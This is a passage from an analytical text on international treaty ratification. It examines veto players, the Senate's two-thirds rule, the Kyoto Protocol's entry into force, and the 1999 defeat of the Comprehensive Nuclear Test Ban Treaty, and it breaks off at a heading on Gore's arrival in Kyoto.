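Whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer has an advantage, because that player can choose a favourite among the acceptable options. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, calls this player the agenda setter and points out that the advantage shrinks as the win-set shrinks. Suppose a president's ideal outcome is 10 on some scale. If anything up to 12 is acceptable, the president proposes 10, but if the limit is 6, the president has to propose something just below 6. If the win-set is empty, it makes no difference who drafts the proposal.

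A government with few veto players can both act and reverse itself quickly. Harrison and Sundstrom (2007), in *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change*, describe how Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, personally decided to ratify the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, over the opposition of business, most provinces and some of his own cabinet. His successors did little to carry out the protocol, and within a few years Stephen Harper's government announced that Canada would not meet its target.

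Counting veto players is also of little use unless we know what the players want. In a critical review of this research, Ganghof (2003) distinguishes statistical studies that assume the players' preferences from those that try to measure them.

### The pivotal senator

The Senate needs a two-thirds majority to approve a treaty. Suppose all 100 senators vote and are ranked from most to least willing to approve it. A simple majority would take 51 votes, so the 51st senator would be pivotal. If the president could satisfy that senator, the 50 more willing ones would vote yes too. Under the two-thirds rule, the pivotal senator is the 67th, so the president has to win over 16 more senators, each harder to please than the last.

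How much harder it is to win 67 votes than 51 depends on how far apart the 51st and 67th senators stand. We can score each senator's reluctance from 0 to 100 by how much the president must concede to win that vote. If opinion is evenly spread, the 51st senator scores 51 and the 67th scores 67.

In a more polarized Senate, the president's party has 55 senators with scores from 0.5 to 27.5, and the other 45 senators score between 78 and 100, both in steps of half a point. The 51st senator now belongs to the president's party and is easier to satisfy than before, while the 67th belongs to the opposition and is harder to satisfy.

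| Distribution of senators | Score of the 51st | Score of the 67th | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 51 | 67 | 16 |
| Polarised, president's party has 55 seats | 25.5 | 83.5 | 58 |
| Polarised, president's party has 45 seats | 75.5 | 83.5 | 8 |

Polarisation greatly widens the gap when the president's party has a majority but less than two thirds of the seats. When the president's party is in the minority, both pivotal senators belong to the other party, so the gap is small and even a simple majority is hard to get. The numbers are invented, but the first situation is familiar, since no party has held two thirds of the Senate since the 1960s. When the current Congress began in January 2025, the Republicans had 53 seats, so a Republican president with a united party needed 14 votes from outside it for a treaty and none for a simple majority.

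Attendance also matters because the two-thirds rule counts only senators who are present and vote. A treaty needs at least two yes votes for every no, so each opponent who stays away reduces the number of yes votes needed by two. The disability convention failed in 2012 with 61 votes in favor and 38 against. It would have passed if five opponents had switched sides or if eight had not voted.

### Two deals and a divided country

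Placing senators on a single line works fairly well for issues that divide hawks from doves, such as arms cuts, but not when some want a treaty to do more and others want it to do less. Putnam notes that in 1919 some American opponents of the Treaty of Versailles thought it punished the losers too severely, while others thought it was too lenient. Any change that won votes from one group could therefore lose votes from the other.

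Putnam's example of voters split 45, 45 and 10 over deals A and B describes this kind of disagreement. With 100 senators in place of the voters, the count looks like this:

| Senators | Order of preference | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A, no agreement, B | 45 | 0 |
| 45 | B, no agreement, A | 0 | 45 |
| 10 | B, A, no agreement | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 55 | 55 |

If the Senate could choose between the two deals, B would beat A by 55 to 45. But senators vote on only one text, so either deal can pass by a simple majority. In Putnam's nearly united country, where 90 percent hold the first view and 10 percent the last, only A can pass. He therefore thought a divided government might be easier to reach agreement with.

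The Senate's two-thirds rule reverses the result. Both deals still get 55 votes in the divided country, 12 short of the 67 they need, so that country can ratify neither. The united country can still ratify A unanimously.

Under simple majority rule, either deal can pass in a divided country because a small group will accept both. A two-thirds rule requires a much larger group. For both deals to reach 67 votes, no more than 33 senators can reject A and no more than 33 can reject B. Even if no senator rejects both, at least 34 must be willing to accept either deal. In Putnam's example, only 10 are. Division can still help under a two-thirds rule, but only if about a third of the chamber is flexible.

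Tsebelis finds a result similar to Putnam's within a single veto player. When a body decides by simple majority, the region in which an acceptable change may lie grows as its members' positions become more scattered. His result also depends on the voting rule.

The Senate's votes on the Treaty of Versailles closely resembled the example. In November 1919 the treaty failed by 39 votes to 55 with a set of reservations attached, and then by 38 to 53 without them. Most senators would have accepted one version or the other, although a small group opposed both. In March 1920 a version with reservations won a majority, 49 to 35, but fell seven votes short of the required two-thirds.

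### When one country's refusal stops everyone

A domestic veto normally keeps one country out of a treaty, and the others can go ahead if the treaty's entry-into-force clause allows it. Governments have good reason to want a demanding clause, because a country that cuts its emissions or gives up a weapon alone bears the whole burden. A demanding clause lets it promise to act only if enough others do. But the clause may also make some countries' ratification indispensable, and then the treaty cannot take effect until their parliaments approve it.

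The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrialised countries. It would take effect 90 days after two conditions were met. At least 55 parties to the underlying climate convention had to ratify it, and they had to include industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. According to McLean and Stone, in *The Kyoto Protocol*, Iceland's ratification met the first condition on 23 May 2002. The second was harder to meet because ratifications by developing countries did not count towards the 55 percent.

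Harrison and Sundstrom put the American share of those 1990 emissions at 36 percent, Russia's at 17.4 and Japan's at 8.5. Australia's was about 2 percent. The table shows the share that would remain if particular countries stayed out and all other industrialised countries ratified.

| Countries outside | Share remaining (percent) | Can the protocol take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 82.6 | Yes |
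| United States | 64 | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.5 | Yes |
| United States, Japan and Australia | about 53.5 | No |
| United States and Russia | 46.6 | No |

Neither the United States nor Russia could stop the protocol alone. When George W. Bush's administration rejected it in March 2001, after the Senate had made its opposition plain, the remaining countries had nine percentage points to spare. Russia's share was larger than that, so the American decision gave Russia a veto. The European Union's members together also had more than nine points, but the EU was the protocol's main champion. Harrison and Sundstrom say that Japan's ratification was necessary too. Japan's share was half a point too small to block the protocol by itself, but it was large enough to do so if another sizeable country stayed out, and Australia refused to ratify in 2002.

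### What Russia got for its ratification

Russia already had generous terms. The protocol let it emit as much as it had in 1990, although the collapse of Soviet industry had cut its actual emissions by more than a quarter. At a conference in Marrakesh in 2001, Russia won nearly twice as much credit for carbon absorbed by its forests. McLean and Stone calculate that this raised its effective limit to 105 percent of the 1990 level and left it with a large surplus of emission rights to sell. In June 2005 a Danish government agency agreed to invest 20 million euros in two Russian power plants in return for emission credits.

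Other countries won concessions too. Japan also held back ratification and gained more freedom to use forests and emissions trading to meet its target. By McLean and Stone's figures, the average limit for countries with targets rose from 96.6 percent of 1990 emissions to 101 percent after Marrakesh. On that measure, the concessions that kept enough countries in the protocol cancelled the entire cut it had promised.

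Russia still delayed ratifying Kyoto. It wanted to join the World Trade Organization, and the EU could block its entry. The EU had demanded that Russia raise its domestic gas prices to world levels, arguing that cheap gas subsidised Russian industry. In May 2004 the two sides settled on easier terms, and Vladimir Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up its ratification of Kyoto. McLean and Stone treat this as an open exchange. Harrison and Sundstrom note that neither side officially confirmed a link, but they find the circumstantial evidence significant. The timing makes a link very likely. Even so, Russia did not join the WTO until 2012.

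Putin's party controlled parliament, so he was less constrained by opposition at home than he could appear from outside. The president of the Russian Academy of Sciences wrote to him that the protocol had no scientific foundation, and his economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, compared it to fascism, but neither man had a veto. McLean and Stone report that Putin had privately told a leading deputy that Russia would probably have to adopt the protocol eventually, but not soon. After he publicly backed it, the State Duma approved it by 334 votes to 73 on 22 October 2004, and the upper house did so within five days. Russia's ratification raised the total from 44.2 to 61.6 percent, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005.

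Putin therefore won the kind of concessions that Schelling expected a negotiator constrained at home to win, although Putin faced no such constraint. His leverage came from the entry-into-force clause and the American withdrawal. He also had little to lose if the protocol failed, apart from the income from selling surplus emission rights.

### Forty-four named states, or any fifty

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect 180 days after every state in its second annex has ratified it, as the Peace and Health Blog (2026) explains, so any one of them can block it. The 44 states in the annex had nuclear power or research reactors when the treaty was negotiated, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, so the list covers the countries best placed to build a bomb.

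Nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing in September 2026. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, which raised the number missing from eight to nine. Tonga's ratification in the summer of 2026 brought the total to 179 but had no effect on entry into force, because Tonga is not one of the 44.

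Each of the 44 listed governments has its own domestic veto players. Suppose each government had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would ratify is 0.95^44, or about 10 percent. Even at 99 percent each, it is only about 64 percent. Real governments influence one another, so American ratification might lead others to ratify, just as American refusal gives them an excuse not to. But because all 44 must ratify, 34 US senators can keep the treaty from taking effect anywhere, and even if they were won over, eight other countries would still have to ratify.

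States that have ratified hold regular conferences to press the rest to do so, but these conferences cannot waive the requirement that the listed states ratify. In a declaration from one conference, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the participating states regret the absence "for many years" of further progress among the listed states.

Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, chose a much easier entry-into-force rule. The treaty would take effect 90 days after any 50 states had ratified it, so no legislature in Washington, Moscow or Beijing could hold it up. Governments adopted it in July 2017, and it took effect in January 2021 without ratification by any nuclear-armed state.

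The nuclear weapons ban treaty binds only the states that join it, and those states have no nuclear weapons to give up. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) counts 101 countries that have joined or are in the process of joining. All nine nuclear-armed states remain outside, as do NATO's members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection. Supporters hope a growing membership will make the weapons harder to defend politically. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* finds that the treaty has passed the halfway mark among the world's states, but that the nuclear powers are investing heavily in larger, more modern arsenals. At the treaty's first review conference, which ended in early December 2026, members agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing. They put off creating an international trust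 fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

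## The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty: a promise the president could not keep

Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, on 24 September 1996. He called it "the longest-sought, hardest-fought prize in arms control history". On 13 October 1999 the US Senate refused its consent by 51 votes to 48. This is probably the clearest American example of involuntary defection since Putnam described the concept. It is also unusual, because the United States had stopped testing before Clinton signed and has not exploded a nuclear weapon since.

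### What the treaty bans

The treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Earlier treaties had banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. This one bans explosions of any size. It does not define a nuclear explosion, but according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five nuclear powers in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) all take it to mean a test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Weapons scientists may still set off ordinary explosives around plutonium if no such reaction starts. In *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, Nikitin (2016) counted 28 of these "subcritical" experiments in Nevada between 1997 and 2014.

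The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations. Some record vibrations in the ground, others record low-frequency sound in the oceans or the air, and the rest sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. On a seismograph, a small nuclear blast can look much like a mining explosion or a minor earthquake, so a member can demand an inspection of the site. The inspection goes ahead if 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's executive council agree. Most of the stations already operate, but inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect, which requires ratification by all 44 states listed in the treaty.

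Ratification would have changed little at the Nevada test site. Congress had suspended testing in 1992 through a law that George H. W. Bush signed, and Clinton kept extending the moratorium. The weapons laboratories were receiving about $4.5 billion a year for "stockpile stewardship", a programme of computer simulations, laser experiments and component tests meant to keep the arsenal reliable without nuclear explosions. The treaty would have turned a reversible policy into a permanent legal obligation.

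### Two years in committee

In September 1997 Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate, where it went to the Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by Jesse Helms of North Carolina. Helms called it "scarcely more than a sham" as a barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. In January 1998 he told Clinton that he would hold no hearings on it until the administration submitted two other agreements he opposed, the Kyoto Protocol and changes to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The administration was holding back the missile-defence changes until the Russian parliament ratified another arms treaty, START II, and the parliament had still not done so when the Senate voted on the test ban.

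The fullest account of what followed is the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, by Daryl Kimball, who directed a coalition of groups lobbying for the treaty. Kimball criticizes his own side. The White House had collected valuable endorsements in early 1998, including from four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the directors of the weapons laboratories, but it did not take the case to senators or appoint anyone to run a campaign. Its national security staff were busy winning approval for NATO's expansion, and then impeachment and the war over Kosovo took up most of the first half of 1999.

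On 20 July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking for hearings and a committee report in time for an international conference on the treaty that autumn. Two Republicans, Arlen Specter and James Jeffords, sent a similar letter. Helms replied to Senator Byron Dorgan, a leading supporter of the treaty, by suggesting that he write to the president and ask him to send the Senate the missile-defence changes and the Kyoto Protocol.

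In the spring of 1999 Jon Kyl, a Republican senator from Arizona, and a few colleagues began canvassing other Republicans, avoiding anyone who might reveal the effort. They also arranged briefings with experts who opposed the treaty, the most effective of whom was James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defence and energy. By Kyl's account, 34 senators had agreed to vote no by 14 September, enough to defeat the treaty even if every senator voted. By the end of the month he had 42.

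The Democrats did not know this. In early September Dorgan threatened to stand on the Senate floor "like a potted plant" and object to routine business until the treaty got a hearing. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on Helms's committee, prepared a non-binding resolution calling for a vote by the end of March 2000. On 22 September Democratic leaders met Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, and discussed whether the Republicans might respond by calling a quick vote. They thought it unlikely and went ahead.

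### A vote at two weeks' notice

Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, offered a quick vote about a week later. His first proposal allowed ten hours of debate and six days' notice. The Democrats got a little more time and on 1 October accepted a vote as early as 12 October. The terms left almost no room for amendments. That mattered because two years earlier the administration had won over sceptical Republicans on the Chemical Weapons Convention by negotiating more than two dozen conditions with them.

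The Democrats accepted terms this bad partly because they had demanded a vote all summer and would have looked foolish turning one down. If the treaty did not come up before the election season, it would probably wait until 2001 or later, and Biden argued that it was better to let the world see who had killed it. Many Democrats also expected to win at least a simple majority, which would give them an issue for the 2000 campaign. White House staff advised the Senate leaders to refuse, because they did not believe anyone could persuade enough Republicans in two weeks.

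Clinton, the secretary of state and the secretary of defence then began the campaign that supporters had wanted since 1997. Four days later, at a White House dinner on 5 October, senators of both parties told the president that he was going to lose. From then on the administration lobbied for the treaty and for a delay at the same time.

The Senate had set the date of the vote by unanimous consent, so any one senator could block unanimous consent to change it. On 11 October Clinton asked Lott in writing to postpone the vote. Treaty opponents also wanted him to agree in writing to withdraw the treaty and not bring it back while he was president, but he refused. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, promised not to reschedule the treaty before 2001 except in extraordinary circumstances, and for a while he and Lott seemed close to a deal. Then Kyl, Helms and three other senators reportedly hurried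 to Lott's office to say they would block it.

Most of the Senate wanted the delay. On 12 October, 62 senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter organised by the Republican John Warner and the Democrat Daniel Patrick Moynihan, asking to leave the treaty until the next Congress. The signatories could have secured the delay themselves, because the Senate had broken off to pass a farm spending bill and needed a simple majority to return to the treaty. If five of the 24 Republicans had joined the Democrats, the motion to return would have failed. The U.S. Department of State's *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999) records that it passed 55 to 45 on a straight party-line vote. Warner explained afterwards that Republicans should never have to challenge their own leader.

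The roll call on the treaty itself appears in the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). Four Republicans voted yes: Specter, Jeffords, John Chafee and Gordon Smith of Oregon. No Democrat voted no, but Robert Byrd answered "present" in protest at the procedure. With 99 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes and fell 18 short.

### Small tests, old warheads and a treaty without end

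Opponents doubted that monitoring could catch a country that cheated carefully. Paul Robinson, director of Sandia National Laboratories, told the Armed Services Committee that tests below one kiloton could be useful for some weapon designs and that monitoring would probably never be good enough to identify such tests. He warned that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept strictly to zero yield while rivals tested just below the limit of detection.

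Supporters conceded that the smallest explosions might escape notice, but argued that such explosions teach a weapons designer very little. According to Kimball, a test below a few hundred tons cannot show adequately whether a two-stage thermonuclear weapon works, and anyone who tests at a larger yield runs a serious risk of being caught. William Cohen, the defence secretary and a former Republican senator, said in *Cohen Testimony on Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) that newcomers to nuclear weapons could not have much confidence in their designs without explosive tests. Opponents wanted a treaty under which any violation could be detected, while supporters were content to detect those large enough to matter.

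The argument over the American arsenal was more technical. Lott and Kyl cited a 1987 laboratory report finding that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. Supporters pointed to a 1996 study by the three weapons laboratories, which reviewed some 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993. Nuclear tests had uncovered less than 1 percent of them, nearly all in weapons that had since left service. Inspectors had found the rest by taking warheads apart. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one counts designs and the other counts defects. Still, the later study suggests that testing was a poor way to find faults in ageing weapons. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, testified that a warhead remade to its original specifications would be as good as new, and that the laboratories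 could repeat this indefinitely.

John Foster, a former weapons designer, opposed ratification on technical grounds alone in *Statement of John S. Foster, Jr. Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (1999). Six former Republican defence secretaries wrote that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline without tests. But the serving chairman of the Joint Chiefs, his deputy and the heads of all four services supported the treaty.

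Each side quoted the three laboratory directors. In February 1998 they said in a statement that stockpile stewardship would allow the country to keep its deterrent without testing. Under questioning on 7 October 1999, they sounded less sure. Bruce Tarter of Lawrence Livermore called the programme "an excellent bet, but ... not a sure thing". In *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship* (1999), John Browne of Los Alamos warned that the weapons' safety and reliability "cannot be taken for granted". The next day, opponents read such remarks out on the Senate floor, and the directors wrote a joint letter saying that there could never be a guarantee, but that they were confident in the programme if Congress kept funding it.

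Some treaty supporters wondered whether the directors had tailored their statements to the side that was winning. Kimball suspected a simpler motive, that laboratories seeking larger budgets tend to stress how hard their work is. But the directors' statements don't really contradict each other, because in each they expected stewardship to work without promising that it would. Senators could fairly vote no on that evidence if they thought the deterrent needed near certainty, or yes if they thought very good odds were enough.

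The treaty's unlimited duration made the missing guarantee harder to accept. The stewardship programme would not be complete for years, so senators had to decide whether to give up testing permanently before they knew how well the programme worked. Supporters replied that any member could leave on six months' notice if its supreme national interests were at stake, and Clinton had promised to use that clause if a serious problem arose with the weapons. Sceptics doubted that a president would ever accept the diplomatic damage of withdrawing.

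American negotiators had initially sought a way out after ten years and permission for some very small tests, but they dropped both in the face of strong foreign opposition. In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons had agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely, and in return the nuclear powers had committed to finishing a comprehensive test ban by 1996. A ban with those terms would not have satisfied the states without nuclear weapons. In Putnam's terms, the changes most likely to add votes in the Senate lay outside other countries' win-sets. After the vote, Brent Scowcroft and Arnold Kanter, who had both served under the elder Bush, proposed renegotiating the treaty, and Kimball replied that 155 signatories would not reopen it.

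### Why it lost so badly

Lott said afterwards that the vote was about "the substance of the treaty, and that's all it was", while Clinton blamed "politics, pure and simple". Kimball agreed with Clinton but also gave him a large share of the blame. In the Arms Control Association's *Today Marks the 10th Anniversary of CTBT "no" vote* (2009), Kimball still thought that miscalculation, ignorance and partisanship had mattered more than the treaty's substance.

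The timing of the commitments is the best evidence that the objections were sincere. Kyl had his 34 votes before Lott scheduled anything, so neither the rushed debate nor the directors' testimony can explain them. The treaty also lost senators who were neither isolationists nor reliable enemies of the president. The Ashbrook Center's *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* emphasizes the opposition of Richard Lugar, a consistent supporter of earlier arms agreements, and Olympia Snowe, a moderate from Maine. Of the five Republicans who had voted in February 1999 to acquit Clinton on both articles of impeachment, Snowe and her colleague Susan Collins opposed the treaty, while Chafee, Jeffords and Specter supported it.

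Hostility to Clinton is easier to see in the scheduling of the vote. Twenty-four Republicans signed a request for delay, then voted the next day to go ahead. Bob Smith of New Hampshire told the Senate that postponement would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty and that there was "no conservative victory in that". A senator worried only about old warheads had nothing to lose from postponement, since the treaty could not bind the country while the vote was delayed.

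Delay might not have saved the treaty either. Even with all 45 Democrats in favour, it would have needed 22 Republican votes. Between 18 and 22 of the 24 Republicans who signed the letter would have had to vote yes, depending on how many of the treaty's four Republican supporters were among them. Some signatories opposed the treaty outright and only wanted to spare the country a public rejection.

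Even the Ashbrook Center's article, which argues that the treaty deserved to fail, contrasts Clinton's small effort with Woodrow Wilson's exhausting tour for the Treaty of Versailles. Clinton's staff thought a loud presidential campaign would harden Republican opposition, and they wanted to negotiate conditions quietly, as they had with the chemical weapons treaty. But Helms allowed no hearings where those negotiations could begin, and the staff found no other way to start them until it was too late in October. An earlier effort might have reached wavering Republicans before Kyl did, though nobody can say how many.

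Private vote counts from 1997 and 1998, taken before impeachment and Kyl's canvass, would help separate these explanations. If they already showed 34 firm opponents, the later quarrels would matter much less. It would also help to know what undecided senators asked for, since someone with a sincere technical worry can usually name a condition that would meet it. Warner did something close to this after the vote, when he proposed a bipartisan commission to devise a better testing treaty. No Republican president has submitted the same text, but that would be the most telling test, because Republican presidents had generally had an easier time with the Senate on arms control.

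Later events count against impeachment as the main cause. Republican opposition hardly moved after Clinton left office in January 2001, even though a National Academy of Sciences panel directly answered the objections of 1999. The panel concluded in July 2002 that monitoring was better than most people supposed, that rivals could not advance much through undetectable tests, and that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing. Spring (2011), in *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, still argued that the original problems remained or had grown worse. This opposition probably reflected both deep conviction and settled party doctrine. Many Republicans distrusted arms control treaties in general. An article in the Washington Examiner's archive, *The Senate Republicans’ Finest Hour* (1999), praised the vote as responsible and courageous and mocked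 an international "arms control" industry.

Opposition to the treaty, often sincere, probably explains why it could not get 67 votes in 1999. Partisanship and bad management better explain why it suffered a humiliating public defeat when it could have stayed in committee. The White House's neglect may be why the treaty fell short of the majority Democrats had expected.

### Was it involuntary defection?

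Clinton wanted the treaty, but he lobbied feebly for it until October 1999 because for two years he wanted other things more. There is little sign that he wanted to lose, as Putnam thought some leaders do. He had asked for approval in two State of the Union addresses, and the defeat embarrassed him in front of every government he had urged to sign.

What he had promised is less clear. His signature legally obliged the United States only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but the political commitment went further, because other governments had accepted a permanent NPT expecting a test ban that would take effect. Thomas Graham, a former arms negotiator, said at a press conference the morning after the vote that important non-nuclear states would see the failure to ratify as bad faith. The Arms Control Association published the press conference as *Damage Assessment*.

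So the United States involuntarily defected from its promise to join the treaty, but it still followed the treaty's main rule by not conducting nuclear tests. Other governments did not get on-site inspections, a treaty in force, or much assurance about what the next president would do.

The case also helps explain why a leader would let a doomed agreement come to a vote, which is a puzzle in Putnam's theory. Clinton did not choose the vote. He had submitted the treaty two years earlier and then lost control of it, first to Helms and later to Senate Democrats who misjudged the count. By 5 October he knew it was likely to fail, and he could probably still have avoided the vote by promising not to revive the treaty. He refused because, as Berger explained, he would not tell the world, in an election year, that the United States was out of the non-proliferation business.

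American refusal became voluntary in 2001, when George W. Bush, who opposed ratification, took office. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively" but never pressed for a vote. Donald Trump's first administration declined to seek one, and Joe Biden supported the treaty but did not pursue ratification because Republicans still opposed it. For other governments, the result was the same under all four presidents, whether the obstacle was in the White House or the Senate.

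### SALT II, the treaty both sides kept without ratifying

After the vote, Lott maintained that the Senate had released the United States from any duty as a signatory. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had already written to foreign governments that the United States would continue to act as a signatory. In American practice, the president decides whether to do so, and the precedent usually cited is SALT II, the second agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

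Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling later to 2,250, with lower limits for missiles carrying several warheads. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 9 votes to 6 that November, but it lacked enough support in the full Senate. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone the debate. His own party controlled the schedule, so he got the delay that Clinton could not get for the test ban treaty, and the Senate never voted on SALT II.

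Carter kept to the treaty because, he said, international law required him not to defeat its purpose. Ronald Reagan had called it "fatally flawed", but his administration also observed its limits, as a matter of policy, provided the Soviet Union did the same. In 1985 the Navy took a missile submarine out of service to stay under one of the ceilings. Reagan accused Moscow of several violations and announced in May 1986 that he would no longer be bound. That November the United States exceeded a limit by fitting one more bomber with cruise missiles. SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if both countries had ratified it, so its main limits lasted almost a year longer than the treaty would have.

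The arrangement held because each side could see roughly what the other was deploying and could respond in kind. Compliance was imperfect, and Reagan could end the arrangement with an announcement. The test moratorium since 1992 has worked similarly. Each nuclear power has gained something from the others' restraint, and none has a legal duty to continue beyond whatever its signature on the test ban treaty imposes.

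### The moratorium since 1999

At the press conference the day after the vote, several of the treaty's supporters expected testing to resume. Spurgeon Keeny, then head of the Arms Control Association, saw a real chance that China and Russia would start again, and Graham feared further tests by India and Pakistan, but none of the four countries has openly tested since. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017.

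Russia ratified the treaty in 2000. In October 2023 Vladimir Putin proposed revoking that ratification to match the American position. Parliament passed the law within weeks, and he signed it on 2 November. Russia remains a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did. Moscow blames Washington for the treaty not taking effect, as the newspaper Kommersant reports in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). That is only partly fair, since the treaty also lacks ratification by eight other listed states, now including Russia. But the American refusal to ratify gave Putin a ready justification for revoking Russia's ratification.

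On 29 October 2025, about an hour before he was due to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump announced that he had ordered the testing of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His officials gave different accounts of what he meant. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the Pentagon was moving quickly. The Kyiv Post's *‘We Are Only Country Doesn’t Test’* reports that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department maintains the weapons, told people living near the Nevada site not to expect a mushroom cloud. Two days after the announcement, the United States cast the only vote against an annual United Nations resolution supporting the treaty and the moratorium, the first time it had opposed that resolution alone.

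Members of Congress introduced bills to block a resumption of testing. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) estimated that preparing a contained underground explosion would take at least 36 months. By December 2025 the administration said it would test if others did, according to the Associated Press' *US official defends Trump’s nuclear test comments* (2025).

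In early 2026 Washington accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. It has made similar accusations against Russia. Nobody has independently confirmed them, and data on the 2020 event from the treaty's stations and other civilian seismic networks are inconclusive. Robinson had described this kind of case to the Senate in 1999, an event too small to identify from a distance. The treaty's opponents were right about the limits of remote monitoring, but the short-notice site inspections that the treaty provides for cannot take place until it enters into force.

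As of late September 2026, the United States had not carried out a nuclear test, and Trump had not repeated his order. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories, set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada. Its purpose, according to NNSA (2026), was to improve the country's ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests.

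## The Kyoto Protocol: signing a treaty the Senate had already refused

The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban three years after Clinton signed it, but it opposed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change before he signed. On 25 July 1997, more than four months before governments met in Kyoto, senators voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign the kind of agreement then under negotiation. The American delegation accepted such an agreement that December, and the United States signed it in November 1998, but Clinton never submitted it to the Senate.

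The signing of the Kyoto Protocol is hard to explain with Putnam's theory, in which leaders anticipate the vote at home and sign treaties they cannot ratify mainly because they misjudge what the legislature will accept. Clinton knew the Senate's position in 1997 because it had already refused the treaty's terms.

### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

The quarrel began in Berlin in 1995. The 1992 United Nations climate convention, which the Senate had approved, set industrialised countries a voluntary goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and most were going to miss it. In Berlin, governments agreed to negotiate binding limits for industrialised countries, but no new commitments for developing countries, including China and India.

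Members of Congress had already asked, at a House hearing in March 1995, for assurances that the United States would not sign a treaty that left out major emitters (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang, 2010, *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol*). The administration accepted the Berlin terms anyway, and many senators felt ignored. Two years later Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, drafted a resolution that about 65 senators sponsored.

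In the resolution (Congressional Record, 1997), the Senate opposed signing any climate agreement that required new limits on emissions from industrialised countries unless it also required "new specific scheduled commitments" from developing countries within the same compliance period, meaning the years in which countries have to meet their targets. It also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, and it wanted any treaty to come with a detailed account of its costs and of the laws needed to carry it out.

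The resolution expressed the "sense of the Senate", which has no legal force, so the president could still sign the protocol. But the two-thirds rule for approving treaties made the resolution hard to ignore. Five senators missed the vote. Even if all five had supported the protocol, Clinton would have needed 62 of the 95 who voted for the resolution to approve a treaty that violated it.

The senators voted unanimously but disagreed a good deal about what the resolution meant. Byrd told the Senate that developing countries did not have to match American commitments and could start modestly, at a pace that suited their level of industrialisation. John Kerry of Massachusetts thought a poor country might take five extra years or longer to reach a goal, and he saw nothing in the resolution inconsistent with the Berlin terms. Byrd replied that it was intentionally inconsistent with them, and that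 a promise from China to negotiate later would not be enough.

Even the two sponsors wanted different things. Byrd believed human activity was probably changing the climate, and he wanted a treaty. Hagel thought scientists had not established that there was a problem. Byrd was willing to explore international emissions trading, in which a country that finds cuts expensive can pay for cuts elsewhere, while Hagel opposed it in any form. James Inhofe of Oklahoma backed the resolution and announced he would vote against the treaty whatever happened.

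The 95 votes therefore establish only that a treaty on the Berlin terms lay outside the American win-set. The senators did not agree on what lay inside it, and a treaty that met both conditions might still have failed. The economic condition was especially open to interpretation because nobody defined serious harm. Hagel quoted a trade union estimate of 1.25 to 1.5 million lost jobs. The administration had promised its own economic model but, by his account, gave up on it the week before the vote.

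The demand for commitments from developing countries had an environmental rationale as well as an economic one. If factories moved from Ohio to China, their emissions would move with them. Hagel predicted that China would overtake the United States as the largest source of greenhouse gases by 2015, and it did so around 2006.

### Gore's arrival in Kyoto

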